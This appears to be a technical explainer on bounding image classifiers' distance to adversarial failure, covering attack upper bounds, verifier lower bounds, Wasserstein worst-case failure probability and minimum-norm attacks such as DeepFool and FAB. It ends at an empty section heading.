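# Bounding each input's distance to failure: attacks from above, verification from below, and what the gap means for Wasserstein failure bounds

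## An input's distance to failure and the two ways of bounding it

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks classify ordinary photographs well, but many of them mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The size of the smallest change that causes an error differs from image to image, and the error rate doesn't measure it. Two classifiers that both label 95% of a test set correctly can differ greatly in how large a change it takes to make them mislabel the images they got right.

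Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that computing this smallest change exactly is NP-hard for the usual kind of network, so researchers bound its size from above and below. An attack searches for a change that causes an error, and the size of any such change it finds is an upper bound. A verifier tries to prove that no change up to some size causes an error, and if it succeeds, that size is a lower bound.

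### The margin and the failure region

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest score. Write $f_j(x)$ for the logit of class $j$ on input $x$, and $y$ for the true label. The margin is the true class's logit minus the best rival's:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

A positive margin means a correct answer. Now hold $y$ fixed and let the image vary. The images with $m \le 0$ make up the failure region (ties count as failures here, so that if there is any failure there is a nearest one). The distance to failure is the size of the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that carries $x$ into this region and still leaves a valid image, with all $n$ of its values between 0 and 1:

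$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) \le 0, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

If the classifier already gets $x$ wrong, $d(x) = 0$, because the distance is defined using the true label, as in Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Frontiers*. Much of the literature instead uses the predicted label and measures the distance from $x$ to the nearest change in prediction. The two definitions agree on correctly classified inputs but differ on misclassified ones, where, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, moving $x$ across the nearest boundary might correct the mistake.

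*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines robustness by the predicted label rather than the true one and averages it over a whole evaluation set, including misclassified inputs. The average therefore rises when a classifier's mistakes are harder to change, and one of the paper's networks had an error rate of 42.6%.

### What a distance of 8/255 means

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Robustness software rescales these values to run from 0 to 1. *Foolbox* (2017), a widely used toolbox, divides by the difference between the largest and smallest allowed values. A change of 8/255, about 0.031, is therefore eight brightness levels, and a change of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, a tenth of the way from black to white.

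The size of a perturbation spread over many pixels depends on how one adds up the changes, and there are four common ways to do so. The table applies them to CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) lists the standard budgets used here, and the last column follows by simple arithmetic.

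| Norm | What it measures | Usual budget | What fits within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any single value | 8/255 | every value moves by 8 levels |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.5 | every value moves by about 2.3 levels, or one value by half its range |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 12 | every value moves by about 1 level, or twelve values go from 0 to 1 |
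| ℓ0 | number of values that change | none standard | a few values change by any amount |

Numbers in different norms are not comparable. A perturbation that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of 1.74 and an ℓ1 size of 96, far over both of those budgets. For any perturbation, the ℓ∞ size is at most the ℓ2 size, which is at most the ℓ1 size, so an input's distances to failure follow the same order.

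Robustness in one norm also does not carry over to another. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, it classified 66.5% of inputs correctly at the ℓ∞ budget and 9.1% at the ℓ1 budget. A distance is meaningless unless its norm is specified, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm as part of the definition of robustness.

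The pixel range also limits ℓ∞ distances. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey one label, so every image of any other class has $d(x) \le 0.5$, whatever the network. Tjeng and colleagues tested networks for handwritten digits at radii up to 0.4, close to this limit.

### The case with an exact formula

For a linear classifier the distance has a closed form. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Ignoring the pixel range for a moment, a correctly classified input has

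$$d(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

where $p$ is the norm that measures the perturbation and $\|\cdot\|_q$ is its dual norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give the short proof. To reach the boundary, $\delta$ has to lower the margin by $|w \cdot x + b|$. Hölder's inequality says that $\delta$ can lower it by at most $\|w\|_q \|\delta\|_p$, and some direction attains that maximum.

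Take an "image" of two pixels, $x = (0.7, 0.1)$, and the margin $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1.8$, which comes to 0.7. The formula gives:

- ℓ∞: 0.7 / (3 + 4) = 0.1. Both pixels darken by 0.1.
- ℓ2: 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. The pixels darken by 0.084 and 0.112.
- ℓ1: 0.7 / 4 = 0.175. Only the second pixel, the one with the larger weight, darkens.

With the pixel range restored, the second pixel, which starts at 0.1, can darken by at most 0.1, so the ℓ1 solution is not a valid image. The best valid change takes the second pixel to zero and makes up the rest by changing the first, which raises the ℓ1 distance to 0.2. The ℓ2 distance rises only from 0.14 to 0.141, and the ℓ∞ distance stays at 0.1.

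Real images show the same pattern. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, showed how to solve the linear problem with the pixel range included. Croce and Hein found that the range matters most for ℓ1, where the budgets are largest. The steepest ℓ1 step alters a single value when the range is ignored, but more than 24 values on average when it is included, for a random image and a budget of 12.

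With more than two classes, each rival has its own such distance, and $d(x)$ is the smallest of them. The nearest rival is not always the runner-up. If the two-pixel classifier had a third class that trailed by 1.2, with a weight difference of (12, 8), the ℓ∞ distance to that class would be 1.2 / 20 = 0.06. This is smaller than the runner-up's 0.1, even though the third class trails by a wider margin. The margin alone is therefore not enough to rank inputs by their distance to failure.

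The same arithmetic gives different distances for targeted and untargeted failures. A targeted failure must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted failure may produce any wrong label. In the example, the distance is 0.1 if the failure must produce the runner-up's label and 0.06 if any error counts. A targeted distance is never smaller than the untargeted distance $d(x)$, so a paper that reports targeted distances will make a network look sturdier than one that reports $d(x)$. Certified radii work the same way. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) finds a radius for each wrong label by binary search and takes the minimum.

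Part of this holds for real networks. A ReLU network, whose units replace negative values by zero, is linear inside each of many small regions of input space. Croce and colleagues compare the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary of the local linear function with the distance from $x$ to the edge of the region where that function applies. If the decision boundary is nearer, the linear formula gives the exact distance to failure. If the edge is nearer, the network's answer cannot change before the edge, so the distance to the edge is a lower bound on the distance to failure, but the formula's value is not a valid bound. Under ordinary training the regions are tiny, and so is the lower bound, so Croce and colleagues devised a training method that enlarges the regions.

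### What each bound proves

Let $u(x)$ be the size of a failing perturbation that an attack has found, and $l(x)$ a radius within which a verifier has proved that there is no failure. Then

$$l(x) \le d(x) \le u(x)$$

and the interval from $l(x)$ to $u(x)$ is the bracket for that input. If an attack fails the network at 0.05 and a verifier certifies it up to 0.02, the gap is 0.03 as a difference and 2.5 as a ratio.

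An attack or a verifier proves something only when it succeeds. One failing image proves that $d(x) \le u(x)$, and anyone can check it by running the classifier once. An attack that finds no failure within radius 0.05 leaves open whether one exists there. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) makes this point explicitly. Likewise, a certificate proves that $d(x) \ge l(x)$ against every attack, including those not yet invented, but a verifier that cannot certify radius 0.05 has not shown that a failure exists there. Most verifiers analyze a relaxation, a simplified problem that includes everything the network can do and some things it cannot, so what blocks the certificate may be something the network cannot do. When neither the attack nor the verifier succeeds at a given radius, it remains unknown whether a failure lies within it.

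A certificate that ignores the pixel range still holds, because it covers all the valid images and some invalid ones, but an attack that ignores the range may return an invalid image, which gives no upper bound on the distance to failure. Searching too small a set is a less serious fault. Croce and Hein showed that earlier ℓ1 attacks could not reach parts of the valid set. The successes of those attacks were genuine, but their bounds were looser than necessary, which made the networks look more robust than they were.

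A lower bound must also be proved, not just estimated. Suppose the true class's lead over rival $j$ cannot shrink faster than $L_j$ per unit of distance. Then the lead divided by $L_j$, minimised over rivals, is a certified lower bound, and for a linear classifier it equals the exact formula. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove this and then estimate $L_j$ from sampled gradients, because it is hard to compute for a deep network. The resulting score, CLEVER, may be close to the true value, but it would be too high if the sample missed a steeper gradient, so it cannot serve as $l(x)$.

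### From single distances to a curve

Benchmarks usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under every perturbation of size up to some ε. Given the distances of $N$ test inputs, this is a matter of counting:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[d(x_i) > \varepsilon\right]$$

The robust accuracy curve is this share as a function of ε. It starts at the ordinary accuracy, since misclassified inputs have distance zero, and never rises as ε increases. A benchmark score is the curve's value at a single ε. Curves for different networks can cross, so a network's rank can depend on which ε is chosen. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues ranked under ℓ2, 17 moved by at least five places as ε varied.

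Attacks give a curve on or above the true one, because replacing $d$ by $u$ in the formula can only add inputs to the count. Certificates give a curve on or below it, because replacing $d$ by $l$ can only remove inputs. The following example illustrates this with five invented inputs.

| Input | $l(x)$ | $d(x)$ | $u(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (misclassified) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
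| C (unresolved) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

At ε = 0.03, the true robust accuracy is 60%, from C, D and E. The attack curve is at 80% because the attack missed B's nearest failure. The certified curve is at 20% because only E has a certified radius above 0.03. Input C is unresolved: the verifier proved no positive radius for it. The certified curve therefore starts at 60%, even though the classifier gets 80% of the unperturbed inputs right.

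In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues tested a small network for handwritten digits whose ordinary accuracy was 98.11%. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the network still classified 95.89% of the test images correctly under a standard gradient attack, while the best earlier certificates proved 94.18% robust. Their exact solver put the true figure at 95.62%. Further attack queries can only lower the upper curve towards the truth, and further proofs can only raise the lower one.

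The full set of distances matters most when a classifier is used on inputs that differ from its test data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass has to move to turn one into the other, and a test input's mass has to move $d(x)$ to reach a failure. The most damaging shift of a given size therefore moves the inputs with the smallest distances first. Its effect depends on how many inputs are close to failure and how close they are, which can't be determined from robust accuracy at a single ε.

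## How distances to failure fix the worst-case failure probability

The images a classifier receives in use rarely follow the same distribution as its test set. If the new distribution lies within a known Wasserstein distance of the test data, the test inputs' distances to failure determine the worst-case failure probability exactly. It can be calculated by sorting these distances once and keeping a running total.

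### Transport cost and the ball around the test data

Picture a test set of $N$ images as $N$ piles of probability, each of mass $1/N$. Turning it into another distribution $Q$ means moving mass, and a transport plan states how much mass goes from each image to each other image. Formally, a plan $\pi$ is a joint distribution over pairs $(x, x')$ in which $x$ follows the test data $P$ and $x'$ follows $Q$. The type-1 Wasserstein distance is the average distance that mass travels under the cheapest plan:

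$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim \pi} \, \|x - x'\|$$

The Wasserstein ball of radius θ contains every distribution $Q$ with $W(P,Q) \le \theta$. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) describes θ as a transport budget. The budget limits the average shift, so a budget of 0.01 allows every image to shift by 0.01, or a tenth of the images to shift by 0.1 while the rest stay unchanged.

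*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) sets the distance between different labels to infinity, so moving probability mass can change an image but not its true label. If that distance were zero, an adversary could create errors by changing the labels of images that the classifier gets right.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, a popular alternative, suits this problem badly. It compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same point, so a Kullback-Leibler ball around a test set contains only reweighted versions of that set, with no new images. It also ignores the distance between points. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate this with the grey-level histograms of a photograph, a copy with less contrast, and a version too dark to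 show much detail. The Wasserstein distance from the low-contrast copy is 30.7 to the original and 84.0 to the dark version. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 5.05 for the original and 2.33 for the dark version, so it ranks the dark version as closer.

### The greedy theorem

The worst-case failure probability $p(\theta)$ is the highest failure probability that an adversary can cause for the classifier by choosing any distribution in the ball. Problems of this form belong to distributionally robust optimization, which looks for decisions that perform well under the worst distribution in a given set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the field to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

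Chen and colleagues state the solution as a theorem. They credit it to Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, and to Gao and Kleywegt, who posted their work independently a few days later. Number the inputs in order of their distance to failure, so that $d_1 \le d_2 \le \dots \le d_N$. The adversary moves them into the failure region in that order, each to its nearest failing image. Moving one whole input by a distance $d$ uses up $d/N$ of the budget, so the distances of the moved inputs may add up to at most $\theta N$. Let $j$ be the largest number of inputs for which they do. If $j = N$, then $p(\theta) = 1$. Otherwise the leftover budget pays for a share $s$ of the next input:

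$$p(\theta) = \frac{j + s}{N}, \qquad s = \frac{\theta N - \sum_{i=1}^{j} d_i}{d_{j+1}}$$

Misclassified inputs have distance zero, so they come first and cost nothing, and $p(0)$ is the clean error.

If ten test inputs have distances to failure of 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15, and the budget is θ = 0.01, the moved distances may add up to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Moving the first four inputs to failure uses 0.09, and the remaining 0.01 is enough to move a fifth of the weight of the input at 0.05. So $p = 4.2/10 = 0.42$. The classifier gets 10% of its test inputs wrong, and a shift that moves images by 0.01 on average can raise that to 42%.

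Splitting an input means showing its failing version some of the time and the original otherwise. Blanchet and Murthy construct the split with a biased coin. Gao and Kleywegt prove that one split is enough, so the worst-case distribution never needs more than $N + 1$ distinct images. They also prove that it makes no difference whether the boundary of the failure region counts as failing. If it doesn't, the adversary can move the input slightly farther, just past the boundary.

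### Why the nearest inputs go first

Take any distribution in the ball, together with its cheapest transport plan. Let $v_i$ be the mass that starts at input $i$ and ends up in the failure region. An input has only $1/N$ to give, so $0 \le v_i \le 1/N$. This mass travels at least $d_i$, so the plan costs at least $\sum_i d_i v_i$, and that sum cannot exceed θ. The failure probability is $\sum_i v_i$. Conversely, the adversary can achieve any set of $v_i$ that meets both constraints by sending $v_i$ to the failing image nearest to input $i$ and leaving the rest where it was. Therefore

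$$p(\theta) = \max_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i v_i \le \theta, \;\; 0 \le v_i \le \frac{1}{N}$$

Ho-Nguyen and Wright point out that this is a fractional knapsack problem. Each unit of mass the adversary moves to failure adds the same amount to the failure probability, but uses $d_i$ of the transport budget. If a plan moves mass from a distant input while a nearer one still has some left, the adversary can move the nearer mass instead, which keeps the failure probability the same and uses less of the budget. No plan can therefore beat moving mass from the inputs nearest to failure first. The argument works whether mass may go anywhere or only to valid images, as long as $d(x)$ is defined under the same restriction.

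Blanchet and Murthy give an equivalent formula, which for a test set reads

$$p(\theta) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda\theta + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0, \, 1 - \lambda d_i) \right\}$$

At the best λ, $1/\lambda$ is a cutoff distance. Inputs closer to failure than the cutoff move, inputs farther away stay, and only mass exactly at the cutoff may be split. In the example, the cutoff is 0.05, so λ = 20, and the two terms are 0.20 and 0.22. Any other λ gives a valid but looser upper bound, such as 0.52 at λ = 10. If θ limits the largest distance that any mass travels instead of the average (the type-∞ ball), the cutoff is θ. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proved that the worst case is then the share of inputs within θ of failure. This share is one minus the robust accuracy curve at θ.

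The distances also determine the shape of $p(\theta)$. While the adversary is moving input $i$, each extra unit of budget adds $1/d_i$ to the failure probability. The adversary moves the inputs with the smallest distances first, so the curve is concave, steepest at the start and flatter later. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that for θ up to $\eta/N$, where η is the smallest nonzero distance, $p(\theta)$ equals the clean error plus $\theta/\eta$. In the example, η is 0.02, so a budget of 0.002 doubles the failure probability from 10% to 20% by moving a single input.

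One can also fix the failure probability and ask for its price. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, restate the theorem in this form. For any positive θ, the failure probability stays at or below a level ε if and only if

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{\varepsilon N} d_i \ge \theta$$

where a fractional $\varepsilon N$ means that the last distance counts in part. Pushing the example to 50% costs (0 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.05)/10 = 0.014. The left-hand side is ε times the average distance among the most fragile ε of the inputs, an average that finance calls conditional value-at-risk. Sturdy inputs don't enter into it. The three largest distances in the example could all be ten times larger, and $p(0.01)$ would still be 0.42.

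### A floor from attacks and a ceiling from certificates

For most networks nobody knows $d_i$ exactly, only the bracket from the certified bound $l_i$ to the attack bound $u_i$. Write $p_l(\theta)$ and $p_u(\theta)$ for the results of the greedy calculation with these numbers in place of the distances. Then

$$p_u(\theta) \le p(\theta) \le p_l(\theta)$$

The proof uses the fact that the distances appear only in the constraint $\sum_i d_i v_i \le \theta$. If some of them shrink, every plan that satisfied the constraint still does, so the maximum cannot fall. For the same reason, the maximum cannot rise if some of them grow. This holds even if sorting by $l_i$ or $u_i$ puts the inputs in a different order from sorting by $d_i$.

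The failing images that the attack found, weighted by the greedy calculation, form an actual distribution inside the ball, and anyone can run the classifier on it. If the attack found nothing for an input, we set $u_i = \infty$, so the adversary leaves that input unchanged and the floor remains valid. The ceiling covers every distribution in the ball, but it requires every $l_i$ to be proven, so an estimate such as the CLEVER score is not enough.

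Suppose that in the ten-input example a verifier certifies half of each true distance, and an attack finds failures 25% farther away than the nearest failures. The table gives the running totals, which the adversary must keep at or below $\theta N$ = 0.1.

| Input | $d$ | Total of $d$ | Total of $l = d/2$ | Total of $u = 1.25d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
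| 3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.1125 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.175 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.475 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.8125 |

With the certified bounds, the budget is enough to move exactly six inputs to failure, so the upper limit is 60%. With the attack bounds, it is enough to move three inputs and three quarters of the fourth's probability, so the lower limit is 37.5%. From the bounds alone, we can conclude that the worst-case failure probability lies between these limits.

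### How errors in the distances carry over

Certified bounds that are too small by a factor $k$ have the same effect as a budget that is too large by a factor $k$. If $l_i = d_i/k$ for every input, the constraint $\sum_i (d_i/k) v_i \le \theta$ is the same as $\sum_i d_i v_i \le k\theta$, and so

$$p_l(\theta) = p(k\theta)$$

In the example, $k = 2$, and the ceiling of 0.60 at θ = 0.01 is the true value at θ = 0.02. The floor of 0.375 is the true value at θ = 0.01/1.25 = 0.008. When the factor varies between inputs and $k$ is the largest, $p_l(\theta)$ is at most $p(k\theta)$. Because $p$ is concave, the ceiling's excess over the clean error is at most $k$ times the true excess. In the example, the ceiling's excess is 0.50 and the true excess is 0.32, a ratio of about 1.6.

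A version of this result doesn't require knowing the true distances. If $u_i \le r\, l_i$ for every input, then the ceiling at θ is no higher than the floor at $r\theta$. In the example, $r$ is 2.5, and the floor at 0.025 is 0.60, the same as the ceiling at 0.01. A factor of $r$ between the distance bounds therefore becomes a factor of at most $r$ in the budget. The effect on the failure probability depends on how steep the curve is at that point.

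Moving every input into the failure region means moving them by the mean distance to failure on average, so $p(\theta)$ first reaches 1 when θ equals that mean, which is 0.065 in the example. The ceiling reaches 1 at the mean certified bound, 0.0325, and rules out nothing from there on. The floor reaches 1 at the mean attack bound, 0.08125.

| θ | Floor (attack) | True $p(\theta)$ | Ceiling (certified) |
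|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.375 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 0.065 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |

Even the mean alone gives a usable floor. A concave curve lies above the straight line between any two of its points, and the floor curve runs from the clean error $e$ at zero to 1 at the mean attack bound $\bar{u}$. So

$$p(\theta) \ge e + (1 - e)\,\frac{\theta}{\bar{u}} \qquad \text{for } \theta \le \bar{u}$$

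With the example's numbers, this is 0.21 at θ = 0.01, well below 0.375. It is still a valid lower bound for a classifier whose developers published only its error rate and the average size of the failing perturbations, if that average covers all inputs and counts misclassified ones as zero.

Unresolved inputs raise the ceiling more than loose bounds do. An unresolved input has $l_i = 0$, so the adversary in the ceiling calculation can move it to failure without using any of the budget θ, and it counts as a failure at every positive θ. The ceiling at positive θ is therefore at least the clean error plus the share of unresolved inputs. At θ = 0 the ball contains only the test data, so the worst case is the clean error whatever the verifier proved. No factor $k$ describes the error in an unresolved input's bound, because multiplying zero by $k$ never gives the true distance.

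How much the ceiling rises depends on which inputs the verifier fails to resolve. Suppose it finds the exact distance of eight inputs in the example and runs out of time on the two farthest from failure, at 0.12 and 0.15. The adversary then gets both without using any budget, and uses the budget on the same inputs as before. Each unresolved input adds its full 0.1, so the ceiling rises from 0.42 to 0.62. If the verifier instead runs out of time on the inputs at 0.02 and 0.03, the ceiling rises only to 0.52. The adversary was going to move those two anyway, so the increase comes only from the (0.02 + 0.03)/10 = 0.005 of budget that they free up.

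### Radii and transport cost must use the same norm

The proof of the greedy theorem relies on mass from input $i$ traveling at least $d_i$, which holds only if $d_i$ and the transport cost use the same norm. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) states that the norm "encodes the transportation costs". The norm measures how far one image moves. It can be chosen independently of the type of the Wasserstein distance, which determines whether θ limits the average move or the largest one. For example, a type-1 ball can use ℓ∞ distances, and a type-∞ ball can use ℓ2 distances.

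Mixing norms can invalidate the bounds. A change of 0.031 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of 1.74. Using 0.031 as the distance when the budget is in ℓ2 understates the distance by a factor of 55, and the resulting lower bound on the worst-case failure probability may exceed the true value.

Conversion is legitimate but can be expensive. For any perturbation δ of an image with $n$ values,

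$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A certified ℓ∞ radius $r$ is therefore also a certified ℓ2 radius $r$. It implies no larger ℓ2 radius, although the true ℓ2 distance may be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times the true ℓ∞ distance. A certified ℓ2 radius $r$ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $r/\sqrt{n}$. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.009. By the factor-$k$ rule, the ceiling at θ from the converted radii equals the ceiling at 55θ from the original radii. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, $\sqrt{n}$ is 388.

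Some of this loss is unavoidable, even if a verifier finds the exact distance in one norm. Converting that distance from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 understates the true ℓ2 distance by a factor of $d_2/d_\infty$, where $d_2$ and $d_\infty$ are the true distances in the two norms. Converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ understates the true ℓ∞ distance by a factor of $\sqrt{n}\,d_\infty/d_2$. The product of these factors is always $\sqrt{n}$, so at least one of them must be at least $n^{1/4}$, which is 7.4 for CIFAR-10.

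Which conversion loses more depends on the classifier. If we ignore the pixel range, a linear classifier whose 3,072 weights are random draws from a normal distribution has ℓ2 distances about 44 times its ℓ∞ distances. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 then loses a factor of 44, while converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ loses a factor of only 1.25. If the classifier instead depends on a single value of the image, the two distances are equal, so converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 loses nothing and converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ loses a factor of 55.

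Attack bounds are easier to carry over, because an attack produces a specific perturbation, which can be measured in any norm if it has been saved. Its size in each norm is a valid upper bound on the distance to failure, but the bound may be loose. An attack that minimises the ℓ∞ size does not limit the ℓ2 size, and it often changes nearly every value in the image. A tight floor for a budget in ℓ2 needs an attack that searches for the smallest failing perturbation in ℓ2.

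## Upper bounds from minimum-norm attacks

A minimum-norm attack tries to solve the problem that defines $d(x)$, which is to minimise $\|\delta\|$ while keeping $m(x+\delta) \le 0$ and $x+\delta$ a valid image. The condition on the margin is the main difficulty, since $\|\delta\|$ is convex and the valid images form a convex set. A network's failure region usually has an irregular edge, with many points that are closer to $x$ than their neighbours but not the closest overall. An algorithm that improves its answer in small steps can stop at any of these local minima. It also needs the gradient of the margin, or of a related loss, to find the direction of the failure region, and that gradient may be almost zero near $x$.

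A two-pixel example helps to compare the algorithms. The input is $x = (0.2, 0.8)$ and the margin is $m = 0.36 - x_1 x_2$, so the classifier fails once the product of the two pixels reaches 0.36. The margin starts at 0.2. The nearest failure in ℓ2 is at about (0.404, 0.892), a distance of 0.223. The edge of the failure region is a smooth curve with only one nearest point, so finding that point is far easier than finding the nearest failure of a real network.

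### A penalty with a tuned weight

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the condition on the margin with a penalty. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max(0, \, m(x+\delta))$$

by gradient descent. This is the untargeted form. Their own version is targeted, so bounding $d(x)$ takes one run for each wrong label. To keep the image valid, they write each pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and optimise $w$, because this expression lies between 0 and 1 for any $w$.

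The attack's result depends on the weight $c$. In the two-pixel example, any $c$ below 0.456 leaves the minimum outside the failure region, so the attack finds no failure. For every larger $c$, the minimum is the nearest failure, but gradient descent may not reach it on a real network. With a large $c$, the first steps reduce the margin as fast as possible regardless of the size of δ, and the search can then settle at a distant local minimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest $c$ that succeeds, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. On handwritten digits, the result was within 5% of the best over all values of $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

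They also tried seven penalty functions, and the best gave perturbations about a third the size of the worst. Penalties based on the network's output probabilities did badly because their gradients are tiny near the original image and large near the boundary, so a $c$ large enough to start the search was about a million times too large by the end. Logit differences change much more evenly from the image to the boundary.

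Under ℓ∞ the size term depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% after each success. The search stops at the first threshold it can't meet, so the bound is coarse. A later method, ALMA, avoids the slow outer search by adjusting the penalty weight during a single run. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that ALMA gives no estimate of how far its answer is from the minimum.

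### Linearising the boundary

DeepFool uses the exact formula for linear classifiers. It replaces the margin with its linear approximation at the current image $x_k$, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{m(x_k)}{\|\nabla m(x_k)\|_2^2} \, \nabla m(x_k)$$

With several classes, each step moves the input to the nearest linearised boundary with another class. At the end, DeepFool lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. Brau and colleagues put the typical number of steps at three, so the attack takes very little compute.

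In the example, a single step of length 0.243 reaches the failure region, and the extra 2% brings the bound to 0.247, which is 11% too large. This happens because the gradient at $x$ points in a slightly wrong direction and DeepFool stops at the first failure it finds, without looking for one closer to $x$. When it takes several steps, each is the shortest from the current image, but together they need not form the shortest route from $x$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the method as greedy and not guaranteed to reach the minimum. The excess distance can be large. On a CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner measured an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.85 for DeepFool and 0.17 for their own attack.

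Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, kept the linearisation and added a pull towards the original image. Let $P(z)$ be the valid image nearest to $z$ on the linearised boundary. Leaving out a small extrapolation that helps to cross the boundary, their attack, FAB, takes the step

$$x_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x_k) + \alpha\,P(x), \qquad \alpha = \min\left\{\frac{\|P(x_k) - x_k\|}{\|P(x_k) - x_k\| + \|P(x) - x\|}, \; \alpha_{\max}\right\}$$

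with $\alpha_{\max}$ at 0.1 for small images. The weight α is small when $x_k$ is already close to the boundary, because the linearisation is accurate near $x_k$ and less so near $x$. Whenever the attack finds a failing image, it moves a tenth of the way back towards $x$ and carries on. At the end it searches along the line from the best failing image to $x$ for the point where the label changes.

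Each of these additions helps in the two-pixel example. Moving DeepFool's answer back along the line to $x$ until it only just fails reduces the bound from 0.247 to 0.228. Linearising the margin there, projecting the original image onto the new boundary and doing both once more gives 0.223, the true distance to three decimals. (FAB would get there more slowly, because α limits how much of this correction it makes in one step.)

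FAB can still end at a local minimum, so it restarts from random points near $x$. Croce and Hein compared attacks on six networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, at five radii each. Under ℓ2, the average robust accuracy was 56.1% with DeepFool, 45.1% with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 35.6% with FAB, where lower means a tighter bound. Under ℓ1, raising the restarts from 10 to 100 lowered FAB's figure from 33.3% to 29.5%, so 10 restarts had missed many nearer failures.

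### Walking along the boundary

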